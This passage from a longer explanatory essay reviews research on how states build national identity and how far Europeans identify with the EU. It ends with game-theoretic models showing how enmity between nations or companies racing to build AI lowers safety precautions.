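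National loyalty could help here, because nationalists often think of the nation as including its future members. In the same example, voters who cared only about their own nation, but counted its future members fully, would support the policy if more than 60 of the 400 units went to future compatriots. That is more likely in a large country. Such voters would still ignore harm that fell only on future foreigners.

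Governments can also give future people a representative. A 2015 Welsh law requires public bodies to consider future generations and created a commissioner to speak for them. The commissioner can review decisions and make recommendations but cannot veto anything, so politicians elected by living voters still make the final choice.

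## How states create national identity, and how quickly it changes

People are easier to tax and regulate if they identify with the nation, so most governments promote national identity through textbooks, flags and national broadcasters. Skaperdas and Testa (2024), in *National Identity, Public Goods, and Modern Economic Development*, use a model close to Shayo's to explain why rulers do this. In the model, people who identify with the nation pay tax on their income and benefit from the public goods it buys. People who keep another identity, such as a tribe or a class, struggle with the ruling elite over their income, through open revolt or evasion.

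That struggle is wasteful. Suppose the elite and everyone else compete for 100 units of income. Each side's share of the income equals its share of the total effort, and effort costs the elite half as much. If each side chooses its best response to the other, the elite wins two thirds of the income, but the two sides together spend 44 units on the struggle. A common national identity avoids this cost. The extra taxes can also pay for roads and schools, which raise the nation's status and attract more people to it.

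The model also predicts that this fails without something to restrain the elite, such as a legislature that can block taxes, because an unrestrained elite taxes so heavily that nobody wants to join the nation. This prediction fits England, Skaperdas and Testa's main example, better than China or Rwanda, where governments with few such restraints still seem to have changed how citizens think.

Such changes can affect three aspects of national identity. The first is salience, which is how readily the identity comes to mind in a particular situation. The second is national identification, which is how much membership counts as part of who a person is. The third is the meaning of membership, which covers who belongs, what the country is like and how a good citizen behaves. A Kenyan watching a football match may think of herself as Kenyan all evening but care no more about Kenya a month later.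 A German born in 1930 and her granddaughter may feel equally German but have very different ideas of what being German means.

### Schooling

Between 2004 and 2010, China's provinces introduced new high school politics textbooks in different years. The government said openly that it wanted to shape students' political beliefs. Students who started high school just before the change used the old books for all three years, while those who started a year later used the new ones.

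For *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Cantoni, Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,954 undergraduates at Peking University in 2013. They compared students from the same province who had used the old textbooks with those who had used the new ones, and used provinces that did not switch in those years to account for ordinary differences between age groups. The new textbooks were far more patriotic, using the word for "homeland" 51 times instead of once and a term for the Chinese as a single people 100 times instead of once.

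Students who had used the new books trusted government officials more, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and considered China more democratic. Their trust in banks, foreign investors and non-governmental organisations did not change, so the books had not made them more trusting in general. Students may have given answers they thought were safe, but 65% rated their trust in local government at 3 or lower on a five-point scale, so many were willing to be critical.

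The effect on national identity is less clear. Students placed themselves on a five-point scale from "world citizen" to "Chinese", and the new books moved them only 0.05 points towards "Chinese" (*p* = 0.51). But the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.21, and its upper end equals 0.3 standard deviations, more than the effect on trust. Allowing each province its own trend raised the estimate to 0.17, about twice its standard error. The study is therefore weak evidence that textbooks leave national identification unchanged. The question also treated being Chinese and being a world citizen as opposites, although a person can identify as both.

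The reform had a clearer effect on what membership in the nation meant to students, who came to see China as a country with fairly honest officials and its own form of democracy. It is hard to say whether other students reacted the same way, because those at Peking University are unusually good at learning textbook material but also have a reputation for being liberal and critical of the government.

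China has since changed its textbooks again. Xu (2025), who reviews Chinese history textbooks since 1949, describes a "unified textbook reform" in 2017 as the start of a new stage. Xu compares the books but not their effects on students, so the review does not show whether the latest ones are more persuasive.

### Broadcasting

In 1994, Hutu extremists in Rwanda killed more than 70% of the country's Tutsi minority. Paul Kagame's government, which came to power afterwards, has tried to replace ethnic identities with a Rwandan one, partly through the state station, Radio Rwanda. Hills block the signal in many villages, so Blouin and Mukand (2019), in *Erasing Ethnicity?*, were able to compare villages with and without good reception in the same districts. They studied 438 people in 52 villages.

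A memory test measured how salient ethnicity was to participants. An interviewer showed them photographs of eight men, four Hutu and four Tutsi, and read out a neutral statement about each, such as that he liked long walks. A few minutes later, participants had to match the statements to the photographs. People who sort others by ethnicity tend to mix up two men from the same group. On average, 86% of participants' errors were within the same ethnic group, compared with about 42% expected from random guessing.

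In villages with good reception, that share was 10 to 13 percentage points lower. Ethnicity was therefore less salient there but still mattered, since roughly 80% of errors stayed within the group. People in these villages were also about 16 percentage points more likely to choose partners from the other ethnic group for a task. In a private trust game, they offered members of the other group 47% more, while their offers to their own group were about the same.

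Villages with good reception differed in some other ways, including their distance from the capital and whether they had been able to receive the station that incited the genocide, and Blouin and Mukand controlled for these two differences. It is harder to tell which broadcasts mattered. Radio Rwanda talked about national identity positively over five times as often as private stations did, but it also carried a soap opera about reconciliation. The psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck had found in an earlier field experiment that this programme made listeners more open to marriage between ethnic groups.

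These results also don't show that anyone felt more Rwandan, because a person can stop noticing who is Hutu and who is Tutsi without becoming more attached to the country.

Radio can also make divisions worse. Blouin and Mukand cite research in which Croats who could receive Serbian radio became more hostile to Serbs.

### Shared events

National football teams can bring compatriots together at little cost to the government, but governments can't control whether they win. Depetris-Chauvin, Durante and Campante (2019), in *Building Nations Through Shared Experiences*, combined the results of 69 official matches with Afrobarometer interviews in 25 African countries. Survey teams had scheduled the interviews long in advance, so whether they interviewed someone before or after a match was largely chance. The researchers compared people from the same country and language group who were interviewed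 within 15 days before or after the same match.

The main question was whether people would choose their nationality or their ethnic group if they had to pick one. The researchers corrected their figures in Campante, Depetris-Chauvin and Durante (2024), *Correction to "Building Nations through Shared Experiences"*, after other economists found errors in the data. A victory made people 4.2 percentage points less likely to put their ethnic group first, a fall of 29% rather than the 37% originally reported. The share who trusted other ethnic groups rose by 14 percentage points, or 30%. Approval of the president did not rise, which suggests that people weren't just in a good mood.

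The role of winning is less certain. In the corrected data, the effect of a draw was not clearly different from that of a victory, so following the match together may have been enough. But only official matches had an effect, not friendly ones. A victory over a traditional rival reduced ethnic identification by about 7 percentage points more than other victories did, although such matches made up less than a tenth of the sample. A separate study of South Africans before and after their country hosted the 2010 World Cup found no change in how they weighed national against ethnic identity.

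The stronger effect of beating a rival suggests that national unity can depend partly on having an opponent. After victories, the share of people who would dislike having immigrants or foreign workers as neighbours rose by 1.9 percentage points. This could be due to chance, but the data are also consistent with a rise of more than 5 points. A real increase would fit Andrew Bertoli's finding that reaching the World Cup led countries to start more military disputes. Football may therefore reduce tension between ethnic groups within a country while increasing tension between countries.

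Depetris-Chauvin and colleagues also compared countries that narrowly qualified for the Africa Cup of Nations with countries that narrowly failed to. In the corrected data, those that qualified had about 8% fewer incidents of political violence over the next 25 weeks. Léonie Delpeyrou and Simone Bertoli (2024), in a replication also titled *Building Nations through Shared Experiences*, counted 41 errors in a sample of 109 cases and found much weaker evidence once they had removed them. (Simone Bertoli is not the Andrew Bertoli who studied the World Cup.)

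Campante, Depetris-Chauvin and Durante (2024) replied that most of these "errors" were choices of method that they considered better than their critics' choices. Both sides could be partly right, but the corrected estimate is only about twice its standard error, so a few disputed cases could make it statistically insignificant. The evidence that football reduces violence is weaker than the evidence that it changes how people describe themselves.

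### Contact through resettlement

In the 1980s, Indonesia's government moved two million people from different ethnic groups into hundreds of new communities. In *Unity in Diversity?* (2019), Bazzi, Gaduh and colleagues compared communities with different ethnic mixes. They measured integration by whether families spoke the national language at home, whether people married outside their ethnic group, and what they named their children. Language is a good test because Indonesian was the mother tongue of only 5% of the population (Marginal Revolution, *E Pluribus Unum*, 2023), so most families who speak it at home have adopted it.

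The effect of diversity depended on the number and size of the groups. Economists often distinguish fractionalisation, *F*, from polarisation, *P*. If *s*ᵢ is each group's share of the population,

*F* = 1 − Σ*s*ᵢ² and *P* = 4Σ*s*ᵢ²(1 − *s*ᵢ).

*F* is the chance that two randomly chosen residents belong to different groups. *P* is highest when residents are split evenly between two groups. A village with that split has an *F* of 0.5 and a *P* of 1, while a village with ten equal groups has an *F* of 0.9 and a *P* of 0.36.

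People integrated more in communities with many small ethnic groups. In communities with a few large groups, they integrated less and became more attached to their own ethnic group. Both effects were weaker where the groups lived in separate neighbourhoods. Communities that integrated more also had more public goods and less ethnic conflict, so mixing groups can lead to either cooperation or rivalry.

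One likely reason is that in a village with ten languages, nobody can talk to most of their neighbours in their own language, so everyone finds Indonesian useful. In a village split between two languages, a family can live mostly among speakers of its own and see the other group as a competitor. The second case resembles the minimal group experiments, where participants always had a single opposing group to beat.

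The study compares one mix of neighbours with another, so it does not show whether resettlement made the average migrant feel more Indonesian than people who stayed at home. But speaking a language at home and choosing a spouse are lasting commitments, so the results are better evidence of deep change than answers to a question about identity asked shortly after a football match.

### When pressure backfires

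After the First World War, several American states banned German from their schools, partly to assimilate the children of German immigrants. The political economist Vasiliki Fouka compared people of German descent who were at school when a ban took effect with those who were slightly older and those in neighbouring states without one. Those affected by a ban later married within their ethnic group more often, gave their children more distinctively German names, and were less likely to volunteer to fight in the Second World War.

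Cantoni and colleagues cite this study as a reason to think Chinese students might have reacted against their new textbooks, but on the whole the students did not. Compulsion alone can't explain the difference, because Chinese students also had to learn the new material for their university entrance exams. But the American bans took something away from a minority, while the Chinese textbooks praised a nation to which nearly all of the students already felt they belonged, and 92% of the students were Han Chinese, the majority group. Chinese students from ethnic minorities might have reacted quite differently, but the survey included too few of them to provide much evidence either way.

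Theories of identity suggest two ways a ban can backfire. In Bisin and Verdier's model, parents work harder to pass on their identity when children are unlikely to pick it up elsewhere. If the school stops teaching German, parents who care about being German have more reason to pass that identity on at home. A ban also implies that people who speak German are not proper Americans, which increases what Shayo calls their distance from the nation. Milder methods may avoid both reactions by letting people add a national identity without giving up the one they have.

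Rwanda's government uses both persuasion and threats. It has outlawed mentioning ethnicity in public discourse and can imprison people it suspects of ethnic prejudice. Critics argue that Rwandans therefore only pretend to get along. Blouin and Mukand tested this by having some participants play the trust game in private and others in public. In villages without good radio reception, offers were over 25% higher in public, as one would expect if people were hiding their distrust. In villages with good reception, public and private offers were about the same.

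The law applied in all the villages, so it seems threats changed public behaviour and radio helped change private attitudes. The study can't show whether the radio would have worked as well without the threats. The groups were also small. 242 people played the private version and 196 the public one, and only some of them had a partner from the other ethnic group.

### How long the changes last

The studies differ greatly in how long after a policy or event researchers measured its effects, and in some studies people were still exposed to it at the time.

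| Means | What changed | When researchers last observed it | Had exposure ended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football victory | Choice between national and ethnic identity | Up to 30 days later | Yes |
| Qualifying for the Africa Cup of Nations | Political violence (disputed) | 25 weeks later | Partly, as the tournament could fall within this period |
| Textbooks in China | Trust in officials, views of Chinese democracy | Nearly 3 years after leaving school | Yes |
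| Radio in Rwanda | Salience of ethnicity, trust | During the broadcasts | No |
| Resettlement in Indonesia | Language, marriage, children's names | About 20 years later | No, most people still had mixed neighbours |
| Bans on German | Marriage, children's names, volunteering | More than 20 years later | Yes |

The effects may have lasted longer than the data can show. The football study used short periods because teams soon play again, which makes it hard to separate the effects of one match from those of the next. In its original data, the effect was larger several days after a victory than immediately afterwards, so it wasn't just a burst of excitement, though it could still have disappeared after two months.

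The Chinese textbook study gives better evidence of persistence than the Rwandan or Indonesian research. Students who had left school almost three years earlier showed much the same effects as those who had left more recently. The Rwandan results can't show what would happen if the broadcasts stopped. The two-decade estimate for Indonesia comes from the 2018 version of the study by Bazzi and colleagues, and people's neighbours probably kept influencing them throughout that time.

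None of these studies tracks how strongly the same people identify with their nation over several years. The football survey comes closest to measuring strength, but it made people choose between two identities. Someone could have switched because they cared more about the nation, cared less about their ethnic group, or had the match on their mind. The lasting effects are on opinions about the country and on habits such as language, and people can change both without becoming more attached to the nation.

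### Whether states can weaken national identity

In most of these cases, people moved from an ethnic identity towards a national one. This shows that identities can change within a generation, and on some measures within weeks, but not that an established national identity would weaken as easily. In Africa and Indonesia, the state supported the policies through its schools, jobs and official language. These would usually work against anyone trying to weaken national identity, who would also need to offer people another group to identify with, of comparable status and not too distant from them.

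Catalonia is a partial exception. The economists Irma Clots-Figueras and Paolo Masella found that people who had more of their schooling in Catalan were more likely to feel more Catalan than Spanish. This is evidence that schools can weaken attachment to a nation-state relative to another group, though here the other group was a smaller nation rather than a larger community. Cantoni and colleagues point out that the Catalan reform changed both the language and the content of lessons at a time of wider political change, so it is hard to tell which of these caused the effect.

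Rulers have little reason to weaken national identity. In the model by Skaperdas and Testa, an elite gains when more people identify with the nation, so it would not fund a campaign to reduce that identification. That may be why researchers have so few cases to study, apart from attempts to build a European identity alongside national ones.

Changing what it means to belong to the nation may be more realistic, because it does not require people to give up their attachment to it. A government could teach that a good citizen helps to solve problems shared with other countries. China's reform had a similar aim, among others: the government wanted students to care more about the environment. If anything, they came to care slightly less, although the difference was not statistically significant. But this was hardly a serious attempt, since "environmental protection" appears four times in the new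 textbooks that Cantoni and colleagues analysed, compared with 282 times for "democracy".

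## Whether people can come to identify with groups larger than the nation

The European Union (EU) is the best-studied attempt to give people a larger group to identify with alongside their nation. Many of its supporters hoped that a common market, common laws and later a common currency would gradually make people feel European. Abramson and Shayo concluded from their model of unions between countries that union alone is unlikely to do this, especially in the most powerful member countries.

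### A dominant core and a country that can leave

The model has two countries, a core and a periphery. In the EU, the core stands for France and Germany, and the periphery for a country such as Greece, Denmark or, before it left, the United Kingdom. The core first sets a policy for the whole union, such as an interest rate or a rule on immigration. The periphery then either accepts this policy or leaves and sets its own. Both countries gain from the union, for instance through trade, so each loses an amount Δ (delta) if the union breaks up. The drawback of sharing a policy is that each country loses the square of the distance between the policy it has and the one it would prefer.

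Suppose each country would lose 4 units of welfare from a breakup and people identify only with their own nation. The periphery then accepts any policy up to 2 units from the one it prefers, because the welfare it loses is the square of that distance, and 2² = 4. The core will also move up to 2 units from its own preferred policy to keep the periphery in. The union therefore breaks up if the two preferred policies are more than 4 units apart.

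A periphery whose people identify with the union will put up with a worse policy, because they also care about what a breakup would cost the core. If λ (lambda) is the core's share of the union's population and γ is again the weight people put on their group's status, the periphery accepts a policy up to a distance *x* from its preference, where

*x*² = Δ(1 + γ) / (1 + γ(1 − λ)).

When γ is 1 and the core has 72% of the population, *x* is 2.5. This version leaves out perceived distance and assumes that the core keeps its compromise policy for a while after a breakup, since complex rules take time to change. The table shows what happens when the core identifies nationally.

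| Gap between preferred policies | Periphery identifies with its nation | Periphery identifies with the union |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Union: core loses 0, periphery loses 1 | Union: core loses 0, periphery loses 1 |
| 3 | Union: core loses 1, periphery loses 4 | Union: core loses 0.25, periphery loses 6.25 |
| 4.25 | Breakup: each loses 4 | Union: core loses 3.06, periphery loses 6.25 |
| 5 | Breakup: each loses 4 | Breakup: each loses 4 |

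At a gap of 4.25, a periphery that identifies with the union stays in even though leaving would save it 2.25 units. At a gap of 3, the core can offer a worse deal because of the periphery's loyalty.

### Which identities last

Identities are fixed in the table, but in the model people choose them too. An outcome is lasting, or an equilibrium, only if each country's policy is its best choice given how people identify, and each person's identity is their best choice given those policies.

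With the gap of 3, if everyone starts out identifying with their nation, the core loses 1 and the periphery 4, while the average loss across the union's population is 1.84. If the two countries have equal prestige in other respects, people in the periphery gain status by identifying with the union instead. The core can then offer them less, and the periphery's loss grows to 6.25, which lowers its national status even further relative to the union's. Abramson and Shayo call this an "identity poverty trap". People in the core now lose only 0.25, much less than the union's average, so they get more status from identifying with their nation, and the outcome lasts because nobody has a reason to change.

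Little would change if people in the core began by identifying with the union. They would care about the periphery's losses but count their own twice, directly and as part of the union's. If the periphery could not leave, the core would move only 14% of the way towards the periphery's preferred policy. The core would still do better than the average, and its people would gain status by identifying with their nation again. In this version of the model, a union in which everyone identifies with the union lasts only if both countries want the same policy to begin with.

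People in a periphery with a prestigious history have good reason to identify with their nation even if the union treats them well, so they accept fewer sacrifices to stay. At a gap of 4.25, a union with such a periphery may break up, while one with a low-status periphery would survive. Abramson and Shayo think this helps explain why Britain left an EU that had accommodated many of its demands, while Greece accepted severe austerity to keep the euro. They also point out that the countries that stayed out of the euro despite being economically suited to it tended to have high status and strong national identification.

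These results depend heavily on the core's power to make take-it-or-leave-it offers. If two equally large countries instead minimised their combined losses, they would choose a policy halfway between their preferences and lose the same amount, so neither would gain status by identifying nationally. Abramson and Shayo find that unions of this kind are most durable when everyone identifies with them. With a dominant core, this is true only if people find it hard to keep feeling European outside the EU.

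If a union has very high prestige, as the United States did after the Second World War, even people who are proud of their region may identify with it. Most global organisations have much less prestige, and a few powerful countries have a large say in their rules. If the model is right, people in those countries are the least likely to develop a global identity just because their government has joined one.

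### How European people in the EU feel

In spring 2026, 75% of people in the EU said they felt they were EU citizens, matching the highest level since the question was first asked in 2010 (European Commission, *Standard Eurobarometer 105*, 2026). But only 29% answered "definitely", while 46% answered "to some extent" (European Commission, infographic on the same survey, 2026). Some people may also simply have been reporting a fact, since EU citizenship is a legal status. A policy brief from EUdentify distinguishes seeing oneself as a member of a European community from feeling attached to it, and this question measures the first more than the second.

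The differences between countries fit the model poorly. Under the model, a low-status peripheral country like Greece should identify with Europe, but Greece had the lowest share of people who felt they were EU citizens, at 56%. Bulgaria, one of the poorest members, had the second lowest, at 57%. Portugal (89%) and Spain (86%), which also went through severe debt crises, were near the top. Years of austerity may have made Greeks resent the EU, and the model does not account for resentment of the group that sets the terms.

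France also fits the model poorly. In a 2014 survey that Abramson and Shayo cite, 59% of French respondents saw themselves as both French and European, and 40% as French only. Before the Brexit referendum, only about 25% of English voters chose both. The model predicts answers like the English ones in a high-status periphery, but France is a core country and should lean more towards the nation than it does. Abramson and Shayo could reply that their model describes the elites or median voters who decide policy, and that the French might have felt even more European if their country had less power in the EU. It would be hard to rule out either possibility with a survey.

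Britain's departure from the EU has not led to the further exits that some people feared. Kommer, Benford and Schmidt report in *10 Years After the Brexit Referendum* (2026) that only 18% of EU citizens and 21% of Britons expect other members to leave. Abramson and Shayo mention that a breakup can show other countries the drawbacks of leaving. If Brexit did this, people may want to stay in the EU without feeling any more European.

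### The Russian threat and European identity

The model also leaves out common enemies, although several successful unions formed against one. *External threats and group identity* (Gehring, 2021) lists the Swiss cantons against the Habsburgs, the Dutch provinces against Spain and the American colonies against England. *Rallying around the EU flag* (2022) adds Germany, which united largely in response to French power under Napoleon. These examples are all successes, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union fought a common enemy in the Second World War but became enemies within a few years.

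Gehring's study, published in final form as *Can External Threats Foster a European Union Identity?* (2022), provides better evidence from Russia's 2014 invasion of Crimea, which few experts had expected. The invasion alarmed people in Estonia and Latvia most, because both countries border mainland Russia and have large Russian minorities, and Russia had justified its interventions as protecting such minorities. Gehring compared changes in attachment to the EU in these two countries with changes in seven other eastern member states. Before the invasion, the level and trend of attachment had been similar in both groups.

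After Russia invaded Ukraine, attachment to the EU rose by 0.17 standard deviations more in Estonia and Latvia than in the other countries studied. That is large compared with the differences between member states before the invasion. National and regional identification did not change, so the stronger attachment to the EU did not replace national identity. Within these two countries, the increase was largest among people aged 65 and over, who had lived under Soviet rule the longest.

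Ethnic Russians in Estonia and Latvia, whom Gehring analysed separately, did not become more attached to the EU. In a Latvian survey, more than 90% of ethnic Russians did not regard Russia as a threat. This makes it more likely that fear of Russia caused the change, rather than something else that happened in the two countries at the time.

It is less clear that fear worked through identity. People in a small country next to Russia have good reason to value the EU for its protection, and may say they feel attached to it for that reason. But support also rose for joint EU debt and common supervision of banks, which would not help stop an invasion. Trust in EU institutions rose too, though people did not become better informed about them. Gehring acknowledges that the study cannot separate identity from self-interest. The effect persisted until 2018, but the fighting in eastern Ukraine also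 continued over that period, so the effect might have faded in peacetime.

A threat from Russia unites Europeans against a common opponent. That is useful for European defence policy but much less useful for reducing global risks, because Russia needs to take part in any agreement on carbon emissions or dangerous pathogens. Rivalry with an outsider can lead people to identify with a larger group while making it harder for them to cooperate with that outsider.

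### Dangers without an enemy

A virus threatens people in every country, so it might unite humanity without a human enemy. An extract from the book *Together Apart* (Social Science Space, 2020) argues that people may come to see all humans as one group if they think the virus itself is the threat, but will not unite across borders if they think the threat is other nations. Both views were common in 2020, when scientists shared data across borders while Donald Trump spoke of the "Chinese virus".

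A danger without an enemy can strengthen a supranational identity, at least in Europe. *Closer during crises?* (Nicoli, van der Duin and colleagues, 2024) found evidence that COVID-19 strengthened people's attachment to Europe, as Russia's invasion of Ukraine did. But Europeans already had common institutions, which bought vaccines for all the member states, and the vaccines went to Europeans first. The rest of the world was still outside the group, so we can infer little from this result about whether a pandemic would make people identify with humanity.

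At least one experiment supports the idea that a common threat can unite people. SPSP, a society of social psychologists, describes a study by Flade, Klar and Imhoff in which members of different groups felt more like a single group after being reminded of a threat they all faced. But identification with humanity has proved hard to change, and the unity people feel after a reminder might not last through an argument over who should pay.

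People can also want countries to work together without identifying with the other countries' citizens. EUCLIME (2026) reports a European Parliament survey in which 89% of Europeans said EU countries should unite more in the face of global threats, including terrorism, cyberattacks and disasters caused by climate change. Someone can agree with this because they want help dealing with these threats.

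Shared experience may also bring people closer, even without a common danger or enemy. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how humanity could unite to address global challenges* reports that mothers felt closer to women around the world if they had experiences of motherhood in common. The mothers indicated how close they felt by choosing between pictures of overlapping circles, one representing themselves and the other the group. This is encouraging, but a bond among mothers leaves out everyone else, and the researchers would need to find something that nearly all people share and care about as much.

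A dangerous technology is harder than a virus to treat as a common threat, because companies in particular countries build it and expect to benefit from it. People who fear AI may therefore come to fear whichever country leads in it, and that fear would divide nations.

### What students learn abroad

Governments have long paid for student exchanges in the hope that people who live among foreigners will come to identify with them. Studies of Erasmus, the EU's exchange programme, have produced mixed evidence that this happens. Mitchell (2015), in *Rethinking the 'Erasmus Effect' on European Identity*, notes that two earlier studies, which surveyed students repeatedly, found no significant effect. Mitchell's own survey followed 1,729 students from 28 universities in six countries and found that those who took part in Erasmus came to identify more as European. *Transnational Contact and European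 Identity* suggests that the earlier studies found no such effect because they concentrated on British students and students in Britain, where attitudes to the EU were unusual.

Stoeckel (2016) found that Erasmus students tended to come home with a stronger European identity, but that this depended on the type of interaction they had while abroad. Erasmus may also miss the young people it could change most, because university students are more likely than others their age to feel European already.

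*Exploring the Microfoundations of International Community* (2014), by Calvert W. Jones, offers a cleaner comparison. Jones surveyed 571 American students from 11 colleges during the winter break of 2008–09. Half had just returned from a semester abroad and half were about to leave for one. All of them had chosen to study abroad, so the two groups probably had similar attitudes beforehand. They had also chosen similar countries, most often Spain, France, Italy and Britain.

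The returning students did not feel more like members of an international community than the students who had yet to leave. They felt no warmer towards the culture of their host country and did not consider its people more trustworthy in general. They even thought they shared fewer values with its people, by about 0.3 standard deviations. The only sign of greater trust was that they were more comfortable asking a stranger in a café there to watch their laptop.

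However, they were less afraid of the country they had lived in. Jones asked how threatening it would be if that country overtook the United States in various ways, on a scale from 1 (not threatening) to 7 (very threatening).

| If the host country… | About to leave | Just returned |
|---|---|---|
| became more powerful economically | 3.22 | 2.84 |
| built a more advanced military | 3.62 | 3.25 |
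| developed the next generation of nuclear weapons | 4.26 | 3.63 |

The nuclear result held up best when Jones controlled for other differences between the groups. The economic result became statistically insignificant with the full set of controls.

The returning students were also prouder of America and identified with it more closely. Jones calls this "enlightened nationalism", but most of it is closer to what psychologists call patriotism. The students were no more likely than the others to believe that America is superior. One wrote that they had valued their American identity more while abroad than they ever had at home. Living in another country seems to have made the students more aware of the differences between nations and less worried by them.

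The drop in fear may help cooperation more than a stronger sense of community would have. Citizens can support a treaty with another country without feeling that they belong together, but they are unlikely to support it if they see every gain for the other side as a danger. People who care a lot about their country's lead may reject a deal that benefits both sides if the other side gains more. If they care about the lead because they fear what the other country might do with its gains, less fear could make the deal acceptable even if they identify with their nation as strongly as before. Jones did not ask about treaties, so it is untested whether less fear would make people more willing to accept such a deal.

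It is also uncertain how far the result extends to rival countries. Most of the students went to allied countries, and perceived threat fell more among those who went to developed countries than among those who went to poorer ones. A semester in China or Russia might have a different effect. Exchanges also reach few people directly. About 270,000 Americans studied abroad in 2009–10. They had all volunteered, so the people most suspicious of foreigners were probably not among them.

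Reducing people's fear of another country is an improvement only if they were more afraid than the threat justified. Estonians had good reason to worry about Russia in 2014, and a good experience studying in Moscow would not have made their border safer.

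## Why national rivalry can reduce safety in a race to build AI

Two governments can both want AI to be safe and still build it carelessly if each fears losing to the other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short mathematical model of this problem. The competitors in the model are "teams" rather than nations, but the enmity between them could reflect national feeling.

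### How the race model works

Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions take time, so a team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. After that, only the winner's safety level matters. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

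Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by *L*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake by choosing a level just below *s* − *L*, which gives it roughly that chance of a safe win. If it stays behind, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*), the leader's chance of success times what that success is worth to the follower. Overtaking is better if

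*s* − *L* > *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* > *L*/*e*.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of *L*/*e*, or full safety if that ratio is above 1. With a lead (*L*) of 0.3 and an enmity (*e*) of 1, its safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. The chance falls to 40% if enmity is 0.5, and to zero if enmity is 0.3 or less.

In the middle case, the leader has a safety level of 0.6 and the follower 0.3. The follower would gain nothing by cutting safety further, because winning at that level is worth 0.3 and losing is worth 0.6 × 0.5, also 0.3. The leader runs a 40% risk of disaster and would like to be more careful, but then the follower would win and the risk would be 70%. These choices are a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing its own choice alone.

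The same ratio holds for more than two teams, since only the top two affect the result. To estimate the overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's skill at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is low, cutting corners matters more than skill. The table applies their formulas with μ = 1, where dropping all precautions helps a team as much as the largest possible difference in skill.

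| Whose capability each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

In the model, lower enmity between teams always reduces the risk of disaster, and adding teams usually increases it. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and with five teams, the best one is seldom weak.

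The teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows a rival is close behind has to cut its precautions, while one that doesn't know must allow for the chance that it would have won anyway, in which case cutting them only adds danger. But when enmity is low, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than for each to know only its own. Spying on a rival's laboratories could therefore raise or lower the risk.

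### Whether enmity is national feeling

In the model, enmity includes every reason a team has to prefer its own victory. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same equations to companies, whose main reason is presumably profit. A windfall clause, which is a promise to share extremely large profits, could lower enmity between companies without changing how they feel about each other.

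A country can also have several reasons for wanting to win. Suppose safe AI brings 10 units of benefit to the country that builds it and 8 to the other. People who only want their own country to do well lose a fifth of the value if the rival wins. Their enmity is therefore 0.2, and a lead of 0.3 in the race is enough for full safety. If they also care about relative status, and value each unit by which their country is ahead as much as each unit it gains, their own victory is worth 12 and the rival's 6. Enmity is then 0.5, and the same lead leaves a 40% chance of disaster.

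Fear can also create enmity, even in people who have no wish to be superior. If people expect the rival to use its AI to coerce them, leaving them with only 2 units, their enmity is 0.8 and the chance of disaster is about 63%. Even someone who cared equally about everyone in the world could have high enmity if they thought the rival would set up a global dictatorship. National feeling is therefore only one source of enmity, and some forms of it add little. For example, a patriot who expects foreign-built AI to benefit compatriots has good reason to put safety first.

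Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams have the same enmity, but with two teams, only the follower's enmity enters the calculation. If the United States is ahead, the safety of American AI depends on how much China dreads an American victory. American leaders who want more room for safety would then have a selfish reason to make China dread it less.

The model leaves out enmities above 1, where a team would rather see a disaster than a rival's success. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning that officials might follow the logic of the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. Accepting a risk that high doesn't take extreme hatred, because in the model a government with an enmity of just over 0.2 would already prefer a certain win with a 20% risk of disaster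 to a rival's completely safe win.

These numbers illustrate incentives and are not predictions, since nobody has measured a government's enmity. The model also treats each competitor as a single team, whereas several American companies are racing each other and would continue to do so even if the United States and China reconciled.

### When each side would hold back if the other did

In other models, what each side expects of the other can decide the outcome. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a game in which players can develop AI safely or unsafely. If each player must stick to one approach throughout, only unsafe development by both is stable when the maximum risk of disaster is below about 52%, and only safe development by both is stable when it is above about 92%. Between these thresholds, which depend on the game's payoffs,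 either outcome can last because each player does best by matching the other. The paper's main experimental finding is that falling behind drives players to develop AI unsafely. This fits the race model, in which the follower is the less careful team whenever there is any danger.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two companies that continually choose how fast to develop AI, from a pause to full speed. Faster progress in safety research, greater danger and more patience all favour a slower pace. But full-speed racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI possibly can. Faster safety research alone may therefore not end a race between competitors who expect each other to keep racing.

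If the real situation is like this, hostility between nations could do harm just by adding to distrust, even if it didn't change what anyone wants. Politicians who announce that a race is under way may help start one.

### AI nationalism as a policy

In *AI Nationalism* (2018), the British investor Ian Hogarth predicted that governments would come to see AI as the key to economic and military power and would protect their own companies. He expected this to speed up an arms race. He used the term mostly figuratively, for competition in which the value of what each side builds depends partly on being ahead.

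The essay lists nine things a government can do, roughly from most to least common at the time. The list starts with paying for research and ends with blocking foreign takeovers, investment and partnerships, and then nationalising AI companies. Hogarth expected the drastic measures to become more common. He regretted that Britain had let Google buy the London laboratory DeepMind for £400 million in 2014, and asked whether the government should try to reverse the sale.

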